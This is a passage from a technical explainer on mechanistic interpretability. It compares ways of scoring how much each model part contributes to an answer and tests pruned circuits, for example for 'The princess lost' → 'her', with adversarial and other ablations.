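Gradient routing mostly avoids this problem because developers can use the routed model itself. They know which weights to ablate to remove its knowledge of biology, and they can measure the effect. However, this doesn't show where an ordinarily trained model stores that knowledge, or how the reserved neurons and heads turn a question about cells into an answer.

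## Scoring how much each part contributed to an answer

Once a developer has divided a model into parts, they can give each part an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to a particular answer. To calculate the score, they first have to reduce the answer to a single number, because a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers often use the log of the correct token's probability, or the difference between the model's scores for two tokens, such as "her" and "his".

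They use only one number partly to save computation. A backward pass starts from one output number and computes its gradient with respect to every activation and weight. Braun and colleagues needed one backward pass per output to score the components of their toy networks. Doing the same for a language model with 50,277 possible tokens would take 50,277 backward passes at every position in the text.

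The number also has to capture the behaviour being studied. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a high or low number in the prompt (the anchor) pulls the model's answer towards it. The researchers used the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and for the option that matches the anchor. Before scoring any parts, they checked that this difference rose and fell with the behaviour.

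### One small example, six answers

Suppose two parts of a network send signals a and b to a unit that adds them up but never outputs more than 1:

y = min(1, a + b)

On some input a = 1 and b = 3, so the output is 1. Either signal would have been enough without the other.

A cheap way to score the parts is to multiply each activation by its gradient:

score(a) = a × ∂y/∂a

The signals add up to 4, far above the limit, so a small change in either has no effect, and both gradients and both scores are 0. Researchers call this saturation. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass to score every part of the model, but it scores a part 0 if that part's effect has levelled off.

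Ablation measures the effect of removing a part:

score(a) = y − (y with a replaced)

The replacement can be zero, the part's average over a dataset (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resampled ablation). Setting a to zero gives min(1, 0 + 3) = 1, and setting b to zero gives min(1, 1 + 0) = 1. Both parts again score 0, even though setting both to zero would reduce the output to 0. Using an average or a value from another input gives the same scores, as long as the replacement isn't negative.

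In other cases the replacement value matters a great deal. If a part has an activation of 5 on every input, zero ablation measures the full effect of that activation, while mean ablation gives the part a score of 0 because it replaces 5 with 5. Replacing activations with zeros can also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, as Arora and colleagues mention.

Ablation also takes a separate forward pass for each part. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the computation for n inputs and k parts as proportional to n × k. Ablating each of the 9,972 alive subcomponents in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would take about three million forward passes for 300 texts.

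#### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching is a form of resampled ablation that uses a matched pair of inputs, one clean and one corrupted, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The researcher runs the model on both and replaces one activation in one run with its value from the other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes putting the corrupted value into the clean run, while Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, do the reverse.

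The direction can change the result completely. Suppose both signals are 0 on the corrupted input. Putting either 0 into the clean run leaves the output at 1, so both signals score 0. Putting either clean signal into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, so both score 1. The first direction tests whether the answer depends on the part, and the second tests whether the part can restore the answer by itself.

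Attribution patching estimates all these swaps at once:

score(a) = (new value of a − old value of a) × ∂y/∂a

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that scoring the whole model takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If we start from the clean run in our example, both estimates are 0, which is correct. If we start from the corrupted run, both gradients are 1, so the estimates are 1 and 3, but the true effects are 1 and 1. The second estimate is too high because the gradient at zero doesn't reflect the limit further along.

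#### Following the whole path

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual values:

score(a) = (a − a₀) × average of ∂y/∂a along the line

If the baseline is zero for both signals, they add up to 4t at a fraction t of the way along the line. The gradient is therefore 1 for the first quarter of the line and 0 after that, so a's score is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 and b's score is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The scores add up to 1, the amount by which the output rises between the baseline and the actual input. This property is called completeness.

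In practice, the program checks only a limited number of points along the line, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass. With ten evenly spaced points, only the first two fall below the limit, and the scores are 0.2 and 0.6.

The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a = b = 0.5, the output is already 1, so both scores are 0. A matched input is a natural baseline, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that matched pairs are much harder to construct for natural text than for templated sentences. When Arora and colleagues had no pairs, they used zero as the baseline.

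The scores also depend on which signals move along the line. If a goes from 0 to 1 while b stays at 3, averaging the gradient gives exactly the change that ablating a would cause, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. Both scores are then 0 again. Researchers call both versions "integrated gradients". Zhang and Wang move one attention head at a time, while the popular method EAP-IG moves the whole input.

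Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added:

score(a) = average over all orders of (output with a and everything before it − output with only what comes before it)

Whichever of a and b comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. The exact calculation needs the output for every subset of parts. The 205 subcomponents that matter at a typical position in Bushnaq and colleagues' model have about 5 × 10⁶¹ subsets, so anyone who uses Shapley values on this scale has to estimate them from a sample.

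| Method | Scores for a and b | Question it answers | Cost for n parts on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 and 0 | Would a slight change in this part change the output? | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Ablation of one part | 0 and 0 | Would the output change if only this part were missing? | n + 1 forward passes |
| Patching into the corrupted run | 1 and 1 | Does this part restore the output by itself? | n + 2 forward passes |
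| Attribution patching from the corrupted run | 1 and 3 | The same question, estimated | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients from zero, all parts together | 0.25 and 0.75 | How much does each part add as they all grow together? | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per point on the line |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | How much does this part add on average over all orders? | Up to 2ⁿ forward passes |

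Every score in the table is calculated correctly, so the developer has to choose between them based on the question they want to answer. Someone who plans to delete only a can rely on its ablation score of 0. If they then delete b because its ablation score is also 0, the output disappears.

### Why scores that add up can still mislead

Completeness makes scores look like shares of the answer, which is much of the appeal of integrated gradients and Shapley values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make the scores useless for a common purpose, predicting how a model's output will change when one input feature changes.

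The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

Two functions of a single input show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input be x = 2. Because there is only one feature, its score must equal f(2) − f(0) to satisfy completeness.

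| Function | f(0) | f(2) | Score | Effect of raising x slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| \|x − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | The output rises by the same amount |

A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no influence. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second mistake by treating Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival.

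The general result requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood of x that the user cares about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, as the class of reasonably sized neural networks is. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing across all the models in the class, because a function can change anywhere between the baseline and x, which changes the score, while its behaviour near x stays the same. A plain gradient does not have this weakness when the question is about a very small change to x.

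The theorems concern input features, and extending them to weights would require a proof that a network's output can vary richly enough as its weights change. The two counterexamples also apply to weights, because they depend only on completeness. Suppose x scales one piece of a weight matrix, so that the piece is absent at x = 0 and has its trained strength at x = 2. A complete score then compares the network with and without that piece, and can be a poor guide to what a small edit to the piece would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a remedy that works for weights too, which is to decide exactly which change matters and then run the model many times with changes of that kind.

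### How close the fast methods come to the slow one

Zhang and Wang compared fast estimates with real activation patching on three kinds of task, in models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it has to end a range of years with a later year. In the third task, it has to recall a fact. For each model and task, the researchers took the five parts with the largest true effects, mostly attention heads, and calculated the average error of those parts' estimated scores as a percentage of the full range of true effects.

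They also tested a correction that takes curvature into account:

score = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the part's activation, g is the gradient, and H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. The correction takes one more backward pass for each part. It can also run in five smaller steps, which take about as much compute as integrated gradients with ten points.

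| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too costly |
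| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too costly |

"Too costly" means about 25 days on one graphics processor for each task, because the researchers integrated separately for each head.

These errors can hide important parts. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens has the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so keeping only the top 20 heads would have excluded it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

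Most of the error comes from the layers after the part being scored. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the part, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the part, and produced errors above 750% when applied to neurons.

But none of the methods worked well on factual recall. More computation doesn't always help. For Pythia-410M on IOI, integrated gradients had an error of 18.8% with about four times the computation listed in the table, no better than with ten points. Integrating over one head at a time should approach the true effect as the number of points grows, so part of this error must come from something other than the number of points.

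Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign for bad estimates: the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every part with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the errors larger than 50%, but only 36% of the flagged parts had such an error. On GPT-2's IOI task, correcting only the parts flagged at a lower threshold gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. The method assumes smooth functions, though. In the example with min(1, a + b), all the curvature is at a single kink. Starting from zero, the estimate for b is 3 and the true effect is 1, but the correction is 0, so the warning ratio is also 0 and the error isn't flagged.

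#### Changing the gradient instead

RelP, which closed the gap between neurons and learned features in Arora and colleagues' experiments, replaces the gradient with a signal computed by holding some quantities constant during the backward pass. These include the attention proportions and rescaling factors, which the replacement models built from transcoders also hold constant. SiLU, a smooth function that many models apply to their neurons, multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP holds that factor constant too.

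RelP has no rule for min(1, a + b), but the same approach would work. Here the unit turns a total of 4 into an output of 1, which amounts to multiplying by 0.25. Holding that factor fixed gives scores of 0.25 and 0.75 in a single backward pass. These match the scores from integrated gradients starting at zero.

Arora and colleagues report that RelP outperformed every other scoring method they tried on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of tests released in 2025. Such benchmarks usually test whether the highest-scoring parts can together reproduce the model's behaviour. Zhang and Wang instead measured whether each part's score was accurate. They didn't test RelP, but they did test GIM, which also changes the gradient and was designed for the kind of test in MIB. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. A method can evidently select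 a good set of parts without accurately estimating each part's separate effect, so the two evaluations can't be merged into one ranking.

### Weights in successive layers multiply

To score a weight, we can use the same formula as for an activation:

score(w) = w × ∂y/∂w

For a rank-one subcomponent u vᵀ, the scores of its entries at one token add up to the subcomponent's activation, v · x, times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Scoring a subcomponent's weights and scoring its activation therefore come to the same thing. But weights differ from input features in one important way, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other. Take a network with one weight in each of two layers:

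y = w₂ × ReLU(w₁ × x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the output is 6. The gradient for w₁ is 3, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for w₂ is 2, so its score is 3 × 2 = 6. Each weight's score equals the full output, so the scores add up to 12. Ablation gives the same scores, because setting either weight to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0.

The raw gradients, 3 and 2, would be even less informative. Changing the weights to w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 6 leaves the output the same for every x but changes the gradients to 6 and 1. Multiplying each gradient by its weight removes this difference, since both scores are still 6.

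Within a layer, scores can add up properly. Suppose we add a second neuron to the network:

y = 3 × ReLU(2x) + 1 × ReLU(4x)

For x = 1 the output is 10. The first-layer weights, 2 and 4, get scores of 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The second-layer weights, 3 and 1, also get 6 and 4. We can reasonably say that the first neuron's weights supplied 60% of the output in either layer. But the scores from both layers add up to 20, twice the output, and in a network of this kind with 50 layers they would add up to 50 times the output.

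Integrated gradients can make the scores add up to the output. If both weights in the first example grow together from zero, each gets a score of 3, and Shapley values give the same split. But in any network made only of weights and ReLUs, integrated gradients from zero give every layer an equal share of the output, so the split across layers depends only on how many layers there are, not on what they compute.

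There is no unique way to divide an answer among layers, so a claim that one layer produced 40% of it means little without the method used to calculate it. In a transformer, the final signal in the residual stream is the sum of what all the layers added, so one method is to credit each layer with its own term. But a late layer may only be passing on what an early layer computed, and this method would give all the credit to the late one.

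Signals can also multiply each other, as they do in models where each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient gives both the full 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at every such multiplication, so each gets 3 and the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues call this the half rule. Splitting the credit equally is a convention, not something the researchers discovered about the model.

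#### Varying the weights themselves

Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, take a different approach to single weights. Older methods vary the inputs and leave the weights as they are. Payne and colleagues also vary the weights, and average the gradient over both:

score(w) = average of ∂y/∂w over a set of inputs and over weight values near the trained ones

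They tested the scores by setting weights to zero in an image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes. When they zeroed weights that the scores linked to a single class, the classifier's F1 score for that class (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell to 0, while its overall F1 score stayed at about 0.60. So the scores find weights that matter more to some images than to others, but they describe a whole class or dataset rather than a single answer.

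The results also depend on how far the weights move. One of the paper's other measures picked out important weights when they moved over a wide range, but unimportant ones when the range was narrow. When researchers add up the scores of many weights to score a larger part, positive and negative values can cancel, so a part full of influential weights can score near zero.

### Scoring the connections between parts

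To follow a computation from layer to layer, researchers also need scores for the connections between parts. Edge attribution patching extends attribution patching to connections by multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the gradient at the receiving part. According to *Beyond Patching*, this takes a small, fixed number of runs instead of one run per connection. Researchers can then score a part by adding up the absolute values of its connections' scores.

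Bushnaq and colleagues score a connection from subcomponent s to subcomponent t as follows:

score(s → t) = (∂a_t / ∂a_s)* × a_s × g_s

Here a is a subcomponent's activation and g is its causal importance, which a separate network predicts. The asterisk means the program blocks the gradient at all other subcomponents, so only the direct effect of s on t counts.

For example, suppose s has an activation of 2 and a causal importance of 1. Raising its activation by 1 raises the activation of the target t by 0.5 directly and by another 3 through an intermediate subcomponent. The ordinary gradient is 3.5, which would give a score of 7. Blocking the gradient at the intermediate subcomponent leaves only the 0.5, so the score is 1. The indirect effect appears in the scores of the other two connections, from s to the intermediate subcomponent and from there to t.

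If the predicted causal importance of s were 0, the score would be 0 no matter how strongly s acted on t. This keeps hundreds of irrelevant connections out of the diagram, but a wrong prediction by the importance network can also delete a real connection.

The score uses a gradient, so saturation is again a problem, especially in attention. Suppose a head is choosing between two tokens, and a subcomponent raises the first token's attention score 5 above the second's, so the first token gets 99.3% of the head's attention. The gradient is then so small that the connection gets a score of only 0.03. Removing the subcomponent would cut the first token's share to 50%, a drop of 0.49, so the score is about fifteen times too small. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their scores tend to underestimate effects in this situation.

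They also average connection scores over a dataset. A connection may raise its target's activation on some texts and lower it on others, so they calculate a second version that ignores the sign of the effect. This prevents the cancellation that Payne and colleagues describe.

A single number can't show how two subcomponents combine, either. A neuron may respond only when both are active, or when either is. To estimate roughly how common such interactions are, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often two subcomponents of a layer's first feedforward matrix push strongly on the same neurons at the same token. In the model's first layer, most pairs overlapped very little. Many of the exceptions were pairs within groups of related subcomponents, or pairs that included one of the few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. The second layer had many more interactions. The first-layer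 result is encouraging, but the measure doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output.

### Splitting attention scores exactly

For one step of the computation, Bushnaq and colleagues can avoid gradients altogether. That step is the comparison of a query with a key, which gives the attention score. The query is a sum of contributions from query subcomponents, and the key is a sum of contributions from key subcomponents. Multiplying two sums gives a sum of products, so the attention score is a sum over pairs:

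contribution of a pair = (v_q · x_now) × (u_q · R u_k) × (v_k · x_then)

The first factor is how strongly the query subcomponent responds to the current token, and the last is how strongly the key subcomponent responds to the earlier token. The middle factor is how well their write directions match in that head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, which is how this model encodes word order. If the three factors are 2, 0.5 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. The contributions from all the pairs add up to the head's score, apart from the small remainder the decomposition leaves out. Calculating them doesn't require choosing a baseline or a path.

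The model's second layer has 48 living key subcomponents and 15 query subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs. One pair, q:316 and k:329, stands out. Its subcomponents are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their contribution is strongest when the tokens are close together and weak or negative when they are far apart, as expected of a mechanism that makes the model attend to the previous token.

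One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The subcomponents q:316 and k:329 have substantial weights across several heads, including this one, and favour nearby tokens in all of them. When the researchers ablated q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Someone who scored whole heads would probably have credited the behaviour to the first head alone.

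That test removes q:316 from all its pairs at once, so it doesn't prove that its pairing with k:329 is responsible. On individual prompts, the researchers also removed only this pair's contribution, and attention to recent tokens fell sharply across the heads. Together, the tests are good evidence that one pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour in several heads. The heads may still pass on different information, since the directions they read from overlap about as little as random ones would, but the researchers consider this evidence weak.

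The same query subcomponent, q:316, has another role when paired with k:119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. It is causally important on 16% of tokens. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at short range in some heads and long range in others. A single score for q:316 would combine the two roles.

The division is exact only up to the attention scores. The head turns these scores into proportions, which depend only on the differences between tokens' scores. A pair that adds 3 to every token's score has no effect on the proportions, so a large contribution matters only if it differs between tokens.

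Pairs also explain why a subcomponent can respond strongly but have little effect. In the same layer, q:308 responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually causally important only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb, as in "there is". Two key subcomponents respond to those words. If neither responds, the last factor in the product is close to zero and q:308 has little effect on attention, however large its activation. When one of them responds, the pair gets a score, but that score can't be divided between the query and the key, just as the output of 6 couldn't be divided between w₁ and w₂.

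## Reducing the scores to a circuit and testing it

Even a short prompt has too many scored parts to study one by one. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 205 subcomponents matter at a typical position, so the three tokens of "The princess lost" involve roughly 600. Many of these help to predict other words, or words at other positions. To explain why the model predicts "her" next, researchers remove as many parts as they can while the model still gives that answer. The remaining parts and the connections between them are the proposed circuit.

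### Pruning to a single prediction

Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and train a new set of causal importances for this one prompt. The original importances were trained to preserve the model's probabilities for every token at every position, but the new ones are trained only to keep "her" likely after "lost". During the 2,000 training steps, one loss term pushes the importances towards zero while others penalise a low probability for "her". Subcomponents whose importance reaches zero drop out of the circuit.

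How likely "her" remains depends on how the researchers treat the subcomponents removed from the circuit. They can switch them all off, leave each one on at a random strength, or use an adversarial search to find the strengths that do the most damage. Pruning with random and adversarial ablations together left 150 subcomponents, while pruning with the removed subcomponents switched off left six. The researchers then tested both circuits in all three ways. For comparison, the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

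| Subcomponents outside the circuit | "Her" with the 6-part circuit | "Her" with the 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| On at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| On at the most damaging strengths found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The top row tests sufficiency, meaning whether the circuit can produce the answer by itself. Six parts pass easily, so the other 144 look superfluous, and they look superfluous with random strengths too. Only the adversarial search shows that the answer also depends on parts outside the small circuit. Pruning with random ablations alone left 14 subcomponents, but that circuit also failed the search, which again pushed "her" below 0.0005.

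### From "princess" and "lost" to "her"

In the 150-part circuit, the two strongest contributions to "her" come through separate pathways. One starts at "princess". In the first layer, a subcomponent of the first feedforward matrix responds to the word and activates a subcomponent of the second matrix. This second subcomponent is polysemantic: it is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. In the fourth layer, a value subcomponent reads the signal at "princess", and attention moves it one token forward to "lost". The key and query subcomponents involved matter on almost every token, which suggests that the model uses its general mechanism for attending to the previous token rather than one specific to gender. An output subcomponent then writes the signal at "lost", raising the score of "her".

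The other pathway starts at "lost". Several first-layer feedforward subcomponents respond to the verb and drive a third-layer subcomponent whose activation depends on context as well as spelling. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like", which is a verb, and 2.9 on the second. This subcomponent drives another in the third layer, which matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, among other things.

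A circuit should also be necessary, so removing its parts from the full model should change the answer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the fourth-layer output subcomponent, the top prediction changed from "her" to "his". This is good evidence for the gender pathway, because the rest of the model was still in place.

The six-part circuit keeps four parts of the gender pathway and two of the verb pathway, but no query or key subcomponents. Without them every attention score is zero, so a head should divide its attention evenly, with about a third going to "princess" in a text of three tokens. The circuit therefore reaches the right answer partly by moving the gender signal to "lost" in a way that the full model doesn't, and the signal would weaken as the text got longer.

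### How six parts can outperform the model

The small circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does because it leaves out the parts that favour other words. Suppose three parts affect the choice between "her" and "the". Part A adds 2 to the score of "her", B adds 3 to the same score, and C adds 4.65 to the score of "the". Converting the scores into probabilities gives:

| What stays on | Score of "her" | Score of "the" | Probability of "her" |
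|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full model) | 5 | 4.65 | 0.59 |
| Only A | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| A, with B and C at half strength | 3.5 | 2.33 | 0.76 |
| A and C | 2 | 4.65 | 0.07 |

A circuit that consists only of A does better than the model. But the model predicts "her" because A and B together outweigh C, and the circuit omits both B and C. Random strengths tend to hide this omission because B and C shrink by the same proportion on average. An adversarial search exposes it by keeping C and removing B. Bushnaq and colleagues give the same explanation for the real circuit, saying that its six parts are enough to make "her" likely but can't suppress the pathways that lead to other words.

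The pruning method also favours circuits that overshoot the model's probability for "her". The loss rewards a high probability, so a circuit that gives 1.000 scores better than one that matches the model's 0.586. Penalising the distance from 0.586 would remove this incentive. The 150-part circuit gives too high a probability when everything else is off and too low a probability under adversarial ablation. The researchers conclude that the circuit still misses some of the relevant computation, and they don't attempt to explain all of its parts.

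### Trying the circuit on similar prompts

If a circuit describes a mechanism rather than one sentence, it should also work on similar sentences. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the six-part circuit on "The lady lost", using the same subcomponents at the same positions. With all other subcomponents off, it predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, as it had for the princess prompt. With the others on at random strengths, the probability fell to 0.275, compared with 0.969 for the original prompt. Testing only with the others off would have missed this weakness. Testing on similar sentences can expose a circuit that fits one prompt by accident, but not a shortcut that happens to work on many prompts.

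They repeated the whole analysis on "The prince lost", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 as the next word. Pruning with adversarial ablation left 160 subcomponents, which kept "his" at 0.383 under adversarial search. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit, 95 also appear here at the same positions. These include the pathway that detects the verb and favours object pronouns. The subcomponents that carry femaleness are absent from the prince circuit.

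When the researchers pruned the prince prompt with everything else turned off, they again got six subcomponents in two pathways. None of the six appears in the small princess circuit. For the verb, the princess circuit has two subcomponents in the third layer, while the prince circuit has two in the first. Both pairs belong to the verb pathway that the large circuits share, so the pruning kept different parts of the same pathway. Someone who compared only the small circuits could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model handles "lost" in two different ways.

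The gender parts of the small prince circuit are less specific than their female counterparts. They respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When run on the princess prompt with only the circuit's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". The researchers suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. The earlier ablation supports this, since removing one part of the femaleness pathway from the full model also produced "his". It is better evidence than the princess test because the small circuit leaves out so much of the computation.

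### Closing an angle bracket

In the second case, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">" after "< u , v". This prediction requires information from the opening bracket three tokens back. Pruning with adversarial ablation leaves 158 subcomponents, while pruning with all other subcomponents turned off leaves 14. Those 14 again predict the bracket correctly on their own but fail completely under adversarial ablation, as before.

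The two largest contributions to ">" come from one subcomponent in the third layer's feedforward network and one in the fourth layer's. Bushnaq and colleagues removed them from the full model, separately and together:

| Removed from the full model | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The fourth-layer subcomponent | 0.158 |
| The third-layer subcomponent | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

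Much of the lost probability goes to other closing marks, such as a round bracket. The model apparently still has the information that something is open, but not which kind of bracket. This shows more about what these two parts contribute than the fall in probability alone.

Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better measure of the effect of removing each part than probability, which can't fall below zero. Removing the parts separately lowers the log-odds by 1.86 and 1.32, and removing both lowers them by 3.22, very close to the sum. Neither part seems to make up for the loss of the other. The drops in probability would suggest that the parts overlap, because the separate drops of 0.389 and 0.304 total 0.693, while the joint drop is only 0.501.

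The bracket case also provides evidence against the small circuit without an adversarial search. The pathway that the researchers trace through the 14 parts carries the bracket signal through attention in the third layer but doesn't use attention in the second. Yet when they removed the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same subcomponents from the 158-part circuit left the probability near 1.000 with everything else off, but reduced it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, so only the adversarial test reproduced the drop seen in the full model.

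A test of necessity can mislead too. In the fourth layer, the researchers removed all but one of the circuit's attention output subcomponents, and the probability fell only to 0.498. Removing the last one essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations that later parts receive. If so, it may be necessary for almost any prediction without carrying information about brackets.

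### Whether the adversarial test is too strict

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem they found with their small circuits to arise wherever researchers choose a circuit by switching parts off without an adversarial search, which they say includes a large fraction of earlier work on circuits. Some earlier methods learn a mask for each part of a network and use those masks directly as the ablations. These methods don't test whether the answer changes when the discarded parts are partly on, though it shouldn't change if it doesn't depend on those parts.

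The argument is plausible, but the study's direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one model with 67 million weights. The researchers did not apply their test to published circuits in other models. Those circuits also use different parts, such as whole attention heads, and often cover many prompts at once.

An adversarial search can also test a circuit unfairly by exploiting the harmless noise from idle parts, as it can when testing the whole decomposition. Using one ablation pattern for many texts gives little protection when the circuit concerns a single prompt, because the search can adapt to that prompt's noise. The search is limited to four steps instead.

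Some of the 150 subcomponents may therefore be in the princess circuit only because they help it withstand ablations that nobody would perform in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues think that all 150 probably play some role, because pruning would otherwise have removed them. But a subcomponent can avoid being pruned by cancelling noise that the search has created. So 150 is the size of a circuit that survives this particular search, and not necessarily the number of parts that produce "her".

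Researchers can sometimes prove that no damaging case exists within stated limits, instead of searching for one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extracts circuits from image classifiers with such guarantees, including robustness to small changes in the image. For one photograph of a bird, it compares a provably robust circuit with one chosen by testing samples. In the first layer, both circuits contain the same three filters, and the robust circuit has a fourth that may help to stabilise the signal where the image was changed. This is a single example, and the guarantee covers changes to the image rather than every combination of ablated parts, but it shows that a sampling-based test can leave out a part that a stricter test keeps.

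### The ablation is part of the question

Most circuit studies ablate activations rather than pieces of weight matrices, so researchers have to choose a value to replace each activation. They can use zero, an average or the value from another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also lists the constant that minimizes the model's loss and the value produced by adding random noise to the input. Researchers also have to decide whether to ablate whole parts of the model or single connections, and at which tokens.

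These decisions can change whether a circuit is judged faithful, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Their main example was a circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The circuit's discoverers had replaced whole parts of the model with averages, except at the tokens where the circuit was supposed to use those parts, and found that the circuit preserved 87% of the difference between the two names' scores.

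Ablating connections instead of whole parts raised the figure, and the median was well above 100% when the test kept the circuit's token positions. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the figure, as did ablating at every token. A result above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, much as the six-part princess circuit favours "her". This suggests that the circuit is incomplete, so a higher percentage is not always better.

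The result also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model gives a difference between the two names of 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit gives 3 and 0.4. Averaging the differences first gives 3.4 / 4.1, or 83%. Calculating each percentage first gives 75% and 400%, which average about 238%. In the real data, the percentages for single prompts ranged into the tens of thousands, so a circuit that matched the model on average could be far off on individual sentences.

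Miller and colleagues also used a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a program, so the right circuit was known in advance. At each position, the network outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each token's position, which the network needs to compute the share. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection drops out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the position information, so the connection stays. Both circuits are correct, but the one found with zeros describes how the network computes the share from scratch, while the other describes only what varies between inputs.

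The choice of ablation also affects the test with two names. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include the parts that make the model output a name at all. Ablating with averages from similar sentences preserves the model's tendency to output a name, so the circuit only has to include the parts that pick between the two.

When Gao and colleagues patched values from a matched prompt into their sparse models, good scores were easy to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. A part can be essential and still have the same activation in both prompts of a pair, so swapping the values has no effect. Patching in averages over the whole dataset gave more complete circuits, but even these did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations whenever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. For instance, if a neuron only needs to be above some threshold when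 a variable contains a string, any other normal value above the threshold should work equally well.

In more recent models, two tests of the same circuit can give very different results. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by replacing everything outside them with values from a corrupted prompt. When it used averages instead, accuracy fell to 0.00 for two circuits that complete documentation in code, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B. A circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92.

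A test can also include more than the circuit it is meant to test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a part if at least one belongs to the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with keeping only the selected connections. Keeping every outgoing connection raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Anyone who publishes a diagram of particular connections should test only those connections.

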